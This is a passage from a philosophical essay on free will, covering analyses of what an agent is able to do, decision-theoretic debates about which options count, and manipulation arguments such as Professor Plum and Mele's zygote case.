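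This handles the red candy but makes the clerk's case difficult. Her honesty is a stable character trait, so it belongs to her frame. If it is firm enough to exclude taking a bribe, she could not have taken one, for the same reason that the man could not take the candy. Sekatskaya and Schurz think a frame is not normally strong enough to determine what a person does, and that only empirical evidence can show whether an impulse is irresistible. But on their account, a very firm character is still an obstacle.

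### Abilities as dispositions

The conditional analysis has a counterpart for fragile things, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. This fails for the glass stuffed with packing foam, and philosophers say that the foam *masks* its disposition. They also imagine a fragile glass that would turn to steel just before the hammer landed. In such cases of *finking*, the disposition would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

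Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara took these cases to show that simple conditionals were the problem, and that the idea behind the conditional analysis was sound. They hold that abilities are dispositions, or bundles of dispositions. In Fara's version, an agent has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances.

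The clerk is disposed to pick up envelopes when she tries to, so by this definition she was able to take the money. Her honesty does not remove that disposition or, strictly speaking, even mask it. Foam masks a glass's fragility by keeping the glass from breaking when someone strikes it. The clerk's honesty keeps her from trying to take the money, so her disposition is not triggered, much like the fragility of a glass on a high shelf that nobody strikes.

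How she became honest makes no difference here. Vihvelin holds that two agents with the same internal make-up, living under the same laws of nature, have the same *narrow abilities*, the ones that depend only on that make-up. A perfect copy of the clerk that came into existence that morning, with no father and no walk back to the shop, would have had the same narrow abilities as she did.

The dispositional accounts deal well with a second case of Lehrer's. A demon has secretly implanted a device in a man's brain. If the man doesn't choose to act, this may cause the demon to press a button that temporarily paralyses him. Suppose this happens. The man is now unable to act, but it is still true that he would have acted if he had chosen to, because the demon would not have pressed the button. To handle such cases for dispositions in general, David Lewis suggested that a thing has a disposition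 only if it has the internal properties that would produce the response. Paralysis removes those properties, so a dispositionalist can say that the man lost the ability to act when the demon pressed the button.

The red candy case is harder for dispositional accounts. The man seems to have the disposition to take a piece when he tries to, but he can't try. Fara argues that his definition gives the right answer, but Randolph Clarke doubts it. In an example of Clarke's that Sekatskaya and Schurz discuss, Bob intends to wave to Cathy, but a momentary glitch in his brain makes it impossible for him to try. He would have waved if he had tried. Clarke objects that dispositional accounts implausibly imply that Bob was able to wave. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also conclude that these accounts inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

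Clarke further objects with a case in which something would prevent an agent from acting if she tried, and neither its presence nor its power to prevent her is up to her. She may keep the general capacity to act, but it is not up to her whether she exercises it, and in an ordinary sense she may well be unable to act.

Whittle makes a related objection using the distinction between *global* and *local* abilities. Sally can sing in a wide range of circumstances but freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. Similarly, the clerk plainly has the global ability to pick up envelopes, and the lawyer and the prosecutor would not argue about that. They want to know what a person could do with this envelope, knowing what it was for.

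Incompatibilists can accept that people in a deterministic world have many global abilities they aren't using. Whittle therefore argues that the dispositional accounts fail to show that free will is compatible with determinism. She thinks determinism threatens only local abilities, if it threatens any.

However, Vihvelin's narrow abilities are more demanding than global ones. As Kittle explains in *Abilities to do otherwise*, Vihvelin distinguishes three senses of "able": skill, narrow ability and wide ability. If Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka, he still has the skill of riding a bicycle, but he lacks the narrow ability because he has temporarily lost the physical and psychological capacity to use his skill. Wide ability also requires an opportunity, as specific ability does.

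A phobia might remove the psychological capacity to use a skill, much as the vodka did. If so, the man offered red candy lacks the narrow ability to take it, and Vihvelin can give the right verdict. But then we need to know what counts as having that capacity and whether the clerk's honesty removes it, which was already in dispute.

Kittle argues that every ability is an ability to do something in a particular set of circumstances, so there is no single ability to walk that a person simply has or lacks. His example is Julian, a frail man who can walk a short way over flat ground but may be unable to walk down a steep slope. If Julian's daughter asks whether he can walk, she may only want to know whether he can get from the car to a coffee shop.

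We could test the clerk similarly by asking whether she would take a bribe larger than the contractor's, one from a friend, or one offered in a month when she can't pay the rent. If she would take a fair share of such bribes, she is able to take bribes in that range of circumstances, even if she refuses the usual ones. If she would take none of them, it is more plausible that she lacks this ability.

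The result depends on which bribes we include. If we consider only situations exactly like that morning, including her resolve to decline, she never takes the money. But if determinism is true, this method would imply that nobody is ever able to do anything except what they actually do. A supporter of such an account therefore has to say how much of the agent's circumstances and state of mind to hold fixed.

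### Context and the facts held fixed

Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer think no single answer is correct. On their view, saying that someone can do something means that her doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context of the conversation determines which ones.

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), Lewis says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has the right kind of larynx and nervous system. He also advises the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he can't speak Finnish. These claims are consistent because his speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not with a larger set of facts that includes his never having learned the language.

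The prosecutor and the lawyer may likewise be holding different facts fixed. Refusing the bribe was compatible with the facts about the colleague's body and the desk, so the prosecutor speaks truly when he says that the man could have refused. It may not have been compatible with those facts plus the facts about his character, so the lawyer may also speak truly when he says that the man couldn't. If determinism is true, a philosopher who holds fixed the whole past and all the laws of nature can add that the man couldn't have done anything except take the money.

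The Finnish example suggests part of the answer to when an agent's upbringing belongs among the facts we hold fixed. If nobody taught the clerk Finnish when she was a child and she hasn't learned it since, she can't answer a Finnish caller now. Anyone choosing someone to answer the phone should hold that part of her history fixed. Her father's lessons in honesty, however, did not leave her without a skill, since she knows how to pick up an envelope and put it in her bag. Holding those lessons fixed rules out her taking the money only if we also hold fixed the character they produced and suppose that it was firm enough to exclude taking a bribe.

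Whether to hold her character fixed depends on why we are asking. A manager deciding whom to leave alone with the cash box has good reason to hold it fixed. He can usefully say "She can't steal," meaning that he can rely on her. A judge deciding whether to punish the colleague should be more careful. If the judge held his greed fixed, it would excuse him, and the greediest officials would have the best excuse. But if she held nothing about a person's mind fixed, she would have to ignore a real phobia. It seems reasonable for her to hold fixed the conditions that stop a person from acting on his reasons, but not what he most wants.

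The clerk at the desk is in a different position, because if she treated her refusal as settled, she would have nothing left to decide.

The encyclopedia describes an objection to this approach. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bicycle. In some conversations it is true that she can ride her bike, and in others it is false. That is fine as a claim about the word "can", but Jane's abilities don't seem to depend on what other people are interested in. A contextualist may reply that nothing about Jane changes from one conversation to the next, and that speakers use the same word to pick out different facts about her. This reply seems right, but it leaves open which of those facts matter to blame. The suggestion above about the judge depends on a view about fairness, which doesn't follow from the meaning of "can".

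Compatibility with the facts may also be too weak a condition for ability, as the dartboard example suggests. Some philosophers therefore require that an agent succeed reliably across similar situations. This requirement makes little difference in the envelope case, because the clerk would rarely fail to grasp the envelope if she reached for it.

Van Inwagen argues that a compatibilist cannot refute the Consequence Argument just by offering an analysis of "can" that makes unused abilities compatible with determinism. The analysis, he says, is her central premise, so she has to defend it against the argument. The encyclopedia suggests a more modest aim. Someone who already doubts the Consequence Argument can use an analysis to explain, to her own satisfaction, how people could have unused options in a deterministic world, though this will not persuade an incompatibilist.

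Late in his life Lewis sketched another account, published after his death. On this account, an agent is able to do something if some basic action, such as moving an arm, would amount to doing it and nothing is an obstacle to her performing that action. This fits the disagreement in court well, but it needs a theory of obstacles, which Lewis only began. Completing that theory would require settling whether a conviction can be an obstacle.

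### "I can do no other"

According to tradition, Martin Luther refused to take back his writings at the Diet of Worms in 1521 with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." Nobody thinks he meant that a phobia prevented him. Daniel Dennett argued in 1984 that Luther might have been literally unable to do otherwise and still have been free and responsible for his choice. The clerk might similarly say "I couldn't possibly" about the bribe.

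Harry Frankfurt called this kind of inability *volitional necessity*. *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) describes people who cannot bring themselves to do something because they care too much about something else. They don't regard this as an outside force, because they are unwilling to oppose it and don't wish to become willing. A man with a phobia usually wants to be rid of it, so he might well accept a pill that let him eat red candy without distress. The clerk would refuse a pill that let her take bribes without distress, for the same sort of reason that she refused the envelope.

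In *Moral Incapacity* (1993), Bernard Williams explains the difference by the connection with deliberation. When someone considers what a course of action would involve and concludes "I can't do that", her incapacity expresses her view of what matters. A phobia doesn't express such a view. Alan may conclude after careful thought that he has every reason to lift the spider out of the bath, and still be unable to do it.

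We can often tell the two apart by changing the agent's reasons. Suppose the clerk learns that the envelope contains back pay the office owes her, and that the contractor is only delivering it. She takes it at once, because her inability depended on believing that the money was a bribe. If Alan learns that the spider is harmless, he still backs away, so his inability persists even without his reasons for avoiding the spider.

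Frankfurt's and Williams's tests can give different results. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but then finds that she can't go through with it. Her deliberation favoured giving up the child, so in that respect she resembles Alan. But she may be glad to discover that she can't, and not want to change, which makes her more like Luther. Real people can also be hard to classify. When the rent is due, the clerk may wish she were less scrupulous, and a man may like having his phobia.

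The conditional analysis does not separate the two kinds of case, because the conditional is true in both. The clerk would succeed if she tried to take the money, and Lehrer stipulates that the man would have taken the candy if he had chosen to.

Sekatskaya and Schurz recognize that Luther's refusal to recant raises a problem for their account. If an agent's deepest convictions belong to his personality frame and rule out every other course, then he could not have done otherwise, and by their main definition he did not act freely. They consider also counting an act as free if it follows from the content of the agent's personality frame, but leave open whether to do so.

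The added clause would count Luther as free, but it seems to count too many other actions as free. A phobia is also part of the frame, so the man's refusal of the candy, which follows from his phobia, would be free too. Excluding it would require a way to distinguish the parts of the frame that express what the agent values from those that merely constrain him, perhaps Frankfurt's test or Williams's.

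These tests bear on sourcehood more directly than on options. They help explain why the clerk's refusal is her own and Alan's retreat is not fully his, but they don't establish that she could have taken the money. If no change in her reasons could have brought her to accept a bribe while her character stayed the same, her conviction ruled out that act as firmly as a phobia would have. We might still say that she had the option because only her own unwillingness stood in the way. But then we need a reason not to count this kind of unwillingness as an obstacle, and the best reason available is that she agrees with it.

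### Four clerks and one envelope

Imagine four versions of the clerk, none of whom takes the envelope. The first has the clerk's strict upbringing and refuses the envelope because it is a bribe. The second has a phobia of banknotes and could not bring herself to touch them even if they were her wages. A hypnotist has made the third unable to form the intention of taking anything from this contractor, though she believes she is refusing for her own reasons. (Real hypnosis may not be so powerful.) The fourth is asleep at her desk because of a sleeping pill, so she neither takes the money nor refuses it.

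The table gives the verdict of each analysis on whether she was able to take the money.

| Cause | Conditional analysis | Conditional analysis with a fixed personality frame | Dispositional accounts | Context-dependent "can" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict upbringing | Able | Able, unless her honesty is firm enough to exclude it | Able | Able given her body and the desk; perhaps unable given her character too |
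| Phobia | Able | Unable | Fara's definition seems to say able; she may lack Vihvelin's narrow ability | Able given her body and the desk; unable given her phobia too |
| Hypnosis | Able | Unable, if the suggestion is irresistible | The same as for the phobia | Able given her body and the desk; unable given the suggestion too |
| Sleeping pill | Able, because she would have to be awake to choose | Unable | She keeps the skill but lacks the narrow ability | Able given only her skills; unable given that she is asleep |

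The simple conditional analysis gives the same answer in every row and is wrong in at least three of them. The other analyses do better because they take the agent's state of mind into account. They give conflicting or uncertain answers about the upbringing because they differ on how firm her honesty is and whether that kind of firmness should count.

We can test the role of history by keeping each condition the same and changing its cause. Suppose the second clerk got her phobia from a father who screamed whenever she touched money. She is no more able to pick up the banknotes than if a fever had caused the phobia. Or suppose a hypnotist gave the first clerk her honesty last week, including the reasons, the feelings and the readiness to accept back pay. None of the table's entries for her would change. They depend on what the condition does now, and its history matters only as evidence of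 that.

Context-dependent "can" is a partial exception, because a speaker may choose to hold facts about the past fixed. Even then, the fact that the fourth clerk swallowed a pill at nine rules out her taking the envelope at ten only because it implies, together with other facts, that she is asleep at ten.

Clarke's objection to the dispositional accounts does make history relevant, because it applies only when it is not up to the agent whether the obstacle is present. If the contractor's rival slipped the pill into the fourth clerk's coffee, it was not up to her whether she took the money. If she swallowed it herself at nine because she knew the contractor was coming and didn't trust herself, the obstacle was there because she chose to put it there. She was just as unable to take the envelope at ten, but she may deserve some credit for that.

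The first clerk's history may also affect whether her refusal is her own. Many people would feel differently about honesty she developed over thirty years than about the same honesty implanted by a hypnotist last week, even if they agreed about what each version of her could do. Sekatskaya and Schurz acknowledge that if someone manipulates a person into having a new personality frame, and she then acts in accordance with it and considers herself free, it is hard to say whether she is. They leave the question for later work.

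In court, then, the lawyer has to show that the colleague's childhood left him with a condition like the phobia, one that stopped him from refusing bribes whatever reasons he had. The prosecutor might ask whether the colleague ever turned down an envelope while an auditor was in the room. If he did, he was able to refuse a bribe when he had a reason he cared about. The lawyer could still argue that his client responds only to the risk of getting caught and cannot see a bribe's wrongness as a reason to refuse it. But that is a narrower incapacity than the lawyer first claimed, and he would have to explain why it excuses a man who knew bribes were illegal and could have refused one to stay out of prison.

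## Which options a theory of choice must count

The lawyers are arguing about a choice the colleague has already made. While he was making it, with the envelope still on his desk, anyone advising him would have needed a list of his options. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, ranks these options, usually by *expected value*. To find an act's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. This calculation doesn't tell us which acts to put on the list. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that theorists usually start from a well-defined set of options, and that there is little philosophical work on what makes something an option.

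Suppose an agent is disposed never to perform a certain act. We could exclude the act from her options because she won't do it, or include it because only her own disposition keeps her from doing it. Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using one example.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, described the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a colleague's book. She is the best person to do it, because she would notice contributions that other reviewers would miss. But if she accepts, she will probably put it off until it is too late for anyone to review the book, which is the worst outcome. Nothing would prevent her from writing the review, since her procrastination is, as Baker writes in *Knowing Yourself*, a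 vice rather than a compulsion.

Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If she accepts, the chance that she will write it is 0.1. The expected value of accepting is then (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 0) = 1.

*Actualists* judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including what she would go on to do. Since 1 is less than 5, they say Procrastinate ought to decline. They would say she ought to accept only if the chance of her writing the review were above 0.5.

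*Possibilists* say that she ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she can carry out over time. The best course she can carry out is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so on this view she ought to accept. Possibilists would say the same if the chance of her writing the review were one in a thousand.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists and possibilists can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do. They disagree about which of those things count as options when we work out what she ought to do.

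*Securitists*, such as Douglas Portmore, count a course of action as an option only if she could form an intention now that would lead her to complete it. Portmore adds that this must not require an attitude she ought not to have. If she would write the review only because she irrationally believed that her life depended on it, writing it would not count as an option.

The securitist's answer depends on why the figure is 0.1. Perhaps any resolution the agent makes today will have collapsed by next week. Or perhaps a resolution would hold nine times in ten, but she will probably accept without making one, just to please the editor. In the second case, accepting with a sincere resolution has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than declining.

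| Why she probably won't write | Simple actualist | Possibilist | Securitist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolution made now would hold | Decline | Accept | Decline |
| A resolution would probably hold, but she probably won't make one | Decline | Accept | Accept, and resolve to write |

Smith also showed why, when we ask what someone ought to do now, we shouldn't treat what she is freely doing now as settled. In Smith's example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally, and she isn't going to accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she ought to accelerate, because this would disrupt traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck.

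This applies to the colleague when the envelope is in front of him. If he could refuse it by deciding to, refusing is one of his options, however strongly he is disposed to take the money. Securitists and possibilists can agree about that, but they disagree about acts he would have to perform later, when his present decision may no longer control what he does.

### What each answer gets wrong

Possibilism can imply that an agent ought to make a choice that will probably end in disaster. Suppose the book's author would lose her job if Procrastinate accepted and didn't write the review, so that this outcome is worth −1,000. The expected value of accepting falls to −899, but possibilists still say Procrastinate ought to accept.

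Possibilists reply that she ought to accept and write the review, but that she has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it. They can also accept that a friend may advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, for example, imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

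This explains the friend's advice better than it helps Procrastinate, who has to decide for herself and knows she is unreliable. We can't solve her problem by dropping the condition and concluding that she ought to decline. Baker cites Lloyd Humberstone's example of someone who is going to stab the person next to him out of irritation. Given that he will do it, he ought to use the shorter knife, but it doesn't follow that he ought to stab the person with the shorter knife.

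The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape duties because of their own bad dispositions. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more diligent professor would have, only because she is likely to neglect it. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Simple actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

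In a milder case that Baker discusses, Bob has just lost a tennis match and is so angry that he will punch his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. Staying away seems wise, but it is also rude, and it is hard to believe that Bob's temper makes rudeness right. Baker thinks ordinary morality is inconsistent here, because we believe both that Bob has a decisive reason to stay away and that nobody can justify a wrong by pointing out that he would otherwise freely commit a worse one.

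The actualists Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that how to evaluate options is a separate question from which options to evaluate. On their view, Procrastinate ought to decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but she ought to accept and write if the choice is between longer courses of action. She can meet both obligations, because if she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that accepting would lead to nothing, and the obligation to decline would disappear. Her laziness therefore doesn't excuse her from the longer course.

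A drawback of Jackson and Pargetter's account is that she ought to accept and write, but it is false that she ought to accept. Baker adds that people don't seem to use "ought" this way. If one adviser tells Bob to walk away and another tells him to shake hands peacefully, they appear to contradict each other. On Jackson and Pargetter's account, both are right and they don't disagree.

Securitism removes the excuse only when a sincere resolution would work, so a professor has a duty to write the review if her resolutions last a month, but not if they last an afternoon. Jacob Ross raises a further problem with the case of Sally, who has an excellent character that kidnappers are going to corrupt through no fault of hers. Of the intentions she could form now and would carry out, the best involves killing one person in five years. When the time comes, she will still be able to avoid killing anyone.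 Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she ought not to. Ross's own version of securitism avoids this conflict by requiring her, at every future time, to do the best she can do at that time.

### Options as decisions

So far, the options have been ordinary acts, such as writing a review. These cause trouble when agents have imperfect information. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, describes someone who sees a man point a gun into a crowd in Times Square and doesn't know that he is an actor with a prop. In one sense, she ought not to shout a warning, because it would ruin the scene. But given the information she has, she ought to shout in the sense philosophers call the *subjective* "ought".

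Schwarz quotes an example by Brian Hedden about the subjective "ought". Jane is hiking and comes to a fast creek. She can wade across it, and doing so would be better than turning back or looking for an easier crossing, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to wade across, even though doing so is within her power and has the highest expected utility.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, proposes that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, not ordinary bodily actions. "Wade across" describes a success, so its value leaves out the chance that the water will sweep the agent away, which the value of "decide to wade across" includes. In Procrastinate, the agent's options would then be the decisions she can make today. She can decide to accept and write, but the writing may not follow. This is close to how the securitist describes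 her situation.

Hedden places two constraints on options. The agent must be able to carry out each option, and her options must depend only on her mental states, so that two people with the same mental states always have the same options. Koon argues that these constraints together imply that nobody ever has any options. He uses a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous, in which a bystander would prevent an agent from making a certain decision but never needs to intervene.

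Suppose a neuroscientist is watching an exact mental copy of the clerk and would block any decision to take the envelope. The copy refuses on her own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. The copy is unable to decide to take the envelope, so by the first constraint she lacks that option. By the second constraint, the clerk lacks it too, even though nobody is watching her, because her mental states are the same. We can imagine a similar watcher for any decision by anyone, so the two constraints together would rule out every option.

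Koon gives up the second constraint. On this view, options are "external", meaning they depend partly on facts outside the agent's mind, even if the options themselves are decisions. An agent can therefore be mistaken about her own options, which is awkward for an "ought" that is supposed to depend on her information. We also can't work out the clerk's options from her character alone.

Schwarz doubts that Alan's terror of spiders keeps him from even deciding to lift one. If it did, lifting a spider might not count as one of his options. Schwarz suggests that Alan can decide to touch the spider but, because of his fear, very much doesn't want to. If so, decision theorists should count the act among his options and give it a very low value. Alan would then resemble the clerk more closely than most philosophers have assumed.

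### Choices without causes

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes another puzzle about how people assess options. Jack needs to get to town. He can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. He isn't rich, and he would hire the limousine only if he were. So someone might argue that he should hire it, since he would be immensely rich if he did.

Nobody reasons like this. We ask what would follow if Jack hired the limousine with the money he has, and we ignore what would have led him to hire it. In Schwarz's terms, we treat each option as an uncaused intervention that enters the world from outside. This is puzzling because we know that choices have causes. The clerk may know that she would take the envelope only if her father had been less honest, but when she considers taking it, she still treats her childhood as fixed.

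To explain the habit, Schwarz asks how we might design a robot that chooses among basic motor commands. A database records what is likely to follow from each command, such as the robot's left arm going up unless a wall is in the way. We wouldn't want the robot to choose a command merely because it would be a sign of a better past, since the robot can't affect the past. The simplest solution is to record the commands' likely effects and leave out their causes. The robot's choices would then seem to it to come from nowhere. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed people in roughly this way, and he regards the resulting picture of agency as a useful fiction.

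If he is right, the feeling of having several options while deliberating is weak evidence that the past left more than one of them open. A robot of this design would treat all its commands as available even if its past allowed only one.

### Deliberating and predicting

People often know something about the causes of their choices. The clerk knows how her parents raised her, so she can predict with some confidence that she will refuse. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended a similar thesis under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

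One argument for the thesis concerns betting odds, which often measure how strongly someone believes something. If we offer the clerk a large bet that she will refuse the envelope, she gains a new reason to refuse it, so the odds she accepts no longer measure what she believed beforehand. Levi also argued that if she is certain that she will choose rationally, and that refusing is the only rational choice, she must be certain that she will refuse. She then no longer considers it possible that she will take the money, so she has nothing to decide.

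Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek have criticized the thesis. One weakness of the argument from bets is that a bet that alters someone's behaviour may be a bad way to measure her belief, but this doesn't show that she has no belief. Baker adds that we constantly predict other people's choices without denying that they are free. He knows that his wife will say no if he suggests eating out, but he thinks she is free to say yes. People also rely on predictions about themselves. Someone who often overeats has good reason not to keep junk food in the house.

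A supporter of the thesis can accept Baker's example because it concerns later choices. Procrastinate can use the figure of 0.1 because it describes what she will do next month, not the choice she is making now. Being certain about a present choice is a bigger problem than being confident about it. In *evidential decision theory*, an act's value depends on how probable each outcome is given that the agent performs the act. The usual formula for this divides by the probability of the act. It works if the clerk gives taking the money a probability of 1 in 100, but yields no value for taking it if she gives it a probability of zero.

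### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed devised a case called *Betting on the Past* in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). An agent is certain that determinism is true but doesn't yet know what she will choose. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P, that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
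| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would bring about. On the usual version, the agent can't affect the past, so the probability of P is the same whichever bet she takes. If that probability is *p*, Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more than Bet 2, whatever *p* is.

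But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, then under determinism the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins a dollar. The $10 win and the $10 loss can't happen in a deterministic world, yet the causal calculation relies on both. Evidential decision theorists recommend Bet 2, and Ahmed agrees.

A causal theorist could follow Cian Dorr in holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary. P would then depend on which bet the agent takes, and the theorist could recommend Bet 2. But Schwarz shows that holding either the past or the laws fixed causes problems.

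His example is Jocasta, who wants only to tell the truth. She is asked whether the world obeys certain deterministic laws, and she is 99 per cent sure that it does. On Lewis's account of local miracles, if she had answered differently, the laws would have been broken. So if the laws hold and she says yes, "no" would also have been true had she said it. If the laws don't hold, "no" is almost certainly true and "yes" is false. "No" therefore has the better chance of being true, though she is nearly certain that the answer is yes. Dorr's account avoids this result, but a similar problem arises if we ask her about a past event that would have been different had she answered differently. We want to vary her answer while holding the past and the laws fixed, and determinism makes that impossible.

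Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which bet to take, but both list two bets as options, even though the past has already ruled one out. The agent doesn't know which one, so she can still use the advice to take Bet 2, although an incompatibilist might object that she has only one option and that advising her makes no sense. A deliberator's list of options can therefore include acts that are possible only as far as she knows, which makes it a poor guide to whether determinism leaves people with real alternatives. Similarly, it may be useful to describe Maier's drone as choosing among options it doesn't really have.

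### Where the disposition came from

Suppose Procrastinate became unreliable by spending twenty years choosing television over work, and a hypnotist made a second professor equally unreliable last week. Each has a 0.1 chance of writing the review, and their resolutions are equally likely to hold. Actualists, possibilists and securitists would each give both professors the same advice. So would Hedden, if the same decisions are open to both professors. A professor's past may help us estimate her chance of writing the review, but once we have the estimate, it doesn't matter how she became unreliable.

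Ross's case has the same feature. He stipulates that the kidnappers corrupt Sally through no fault of her own, but Portmore's view would imply the same thing if she were going to corrupt herself. In *Betting on the Past*, the causes of the agent's choice affect what she should do, but only because she is betting on them.

These theories have more implications for dispositions that are still forming. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. If he plays video games instead, he will become more selfish and spend the money on more games. Possibilists permit him to play the games, because he could still give the money away afterwards. Actualists say that he ought to read. So an actualist can tell Andy to improve his character if she knows what reading tonight would change, even if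 she doesn't know what made him apathetic.

Baker comes closer to explaining why we might blame the two professors differently. He suggests treating self-control as an imperfect skill, and thinks that blaming people whose temptations are manageable encourages them to improve it. But his account too depends on how well someone can control herself, and the two professors have equal self-control. Anyone who thinks the hypnotist's victim deserves less blame needs a principle about how people acquire their dispositions.

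## Invented cases of manipulated and designed agents

Philosophers look for such a principle by inventing two agents who have the same beliefs, desires and values when they act but who acquired them differently. If one seems to deserve blame and the other doesn't, the explanation has to lie in their pasts. Real people seldom match this closely, because those with different childhoods usually grow up to have different beliefs, desires and values. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, calls what the two agents share their *internal condition*, which includes every psychological fact about an agent at that moment except how she came to be that way.

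The early cases used crude agents. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* quotes one that Richard Taylor published in 1963. A physiologist has wired a man to buttons that each make him will a different movement. The physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands, aims it and presses the button for squeezing a finger, and the shot kills a passerby. Nothing stops the man from doing what he wills, so he acts freely on some older compatibilist theories, but Taylor thought he was a puppet. Robert Kane used the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose founder has conditioned people since childhood to want only what they can have. They do as they please and are content with their desires, but Kane thinks they lack free will because other people created their purposes.

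A compatibilist can answer Taylor by requiring more than unobstructed volitions, so later writers have tried to invent agents who meet all of the compatibilists' requirements.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defends the best-known argument of this kind, in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the conditions of several compatibilist theories. He acts in character. The desire he acts on is not irresistible, and he wants to have it. He is reasons-responsive, so he would have spared White in some situations where his reasons were different. He also understands moral reasons and sometimes controls himself because of them.

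There are four versions of the story, and in each of them earlier causes determine Plum's decision:

1. *The button.* Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. *The program.* Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, though not always. They never intervene again, but the program leads him to kill White when the occasion arises.
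3. *The upbringing.* Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way, when he was too young to resist.
4. *The ordinary case.* Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and he has the same selfish streak.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

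1. Plum is not free or morally responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between any case and the next can explain, in a principled way, why he would be responsible in one but not in the other.
3. So Plum is not free or morally responsible in the ordinary case.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. Nothing in the ordinary case is unique to Plum, so if the argument works, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Pereboom means responsibility in a demanding sense, on which a wrongdoer deserves blame just for what he knowingly did, not because blaming him would do some good.

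Like the Consequence Argument, this argument gives the clerk's colleague no excuse that other officials lack. It moves from a Plum with an upbringing like the colleague's to a Plum whose upbringing was normal, and concludes that both are excused.

### The goddess and the zygote

Critics complained that a man is hardly a normal agent if scientists adjust his brain. Mele's *zygote argument*, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), avoids the complaint because nobody manipulates the agent after conception. Fischer quotes it in full in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She deduces from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe that a zygote with a particular constitution, placed in Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie,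 grows up mentally healthy and unusually self-controlled, and nobody coerces him. Thirty years after Diana creates the zygote, he considers the act that will bring about the event, judges that it is best and does it.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Because of how his zygote came to exist in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
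2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, since he is undecided about the first premise.

Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The premises would show that people in deterministic universes are never free, but not that determinism is the reason. Ernie may be unfree because he didn't make himself, and nobody makes himself in an indeterministic universe either. Mickelson calls this bad luck in one's constitution. If this is right, the story of the goddess only illustrates Galen Strawson's regress about choosing one's own character.

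### Is manipulation different from ordinary causes?

McKenna named the two main replies. Those who give a *soft-line* reply accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible but argue that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a relevant way. Those who give a *hard-line* reply accept that there is no relevant difference and deny that anyone has shown that the manipulated agent is not responsible.

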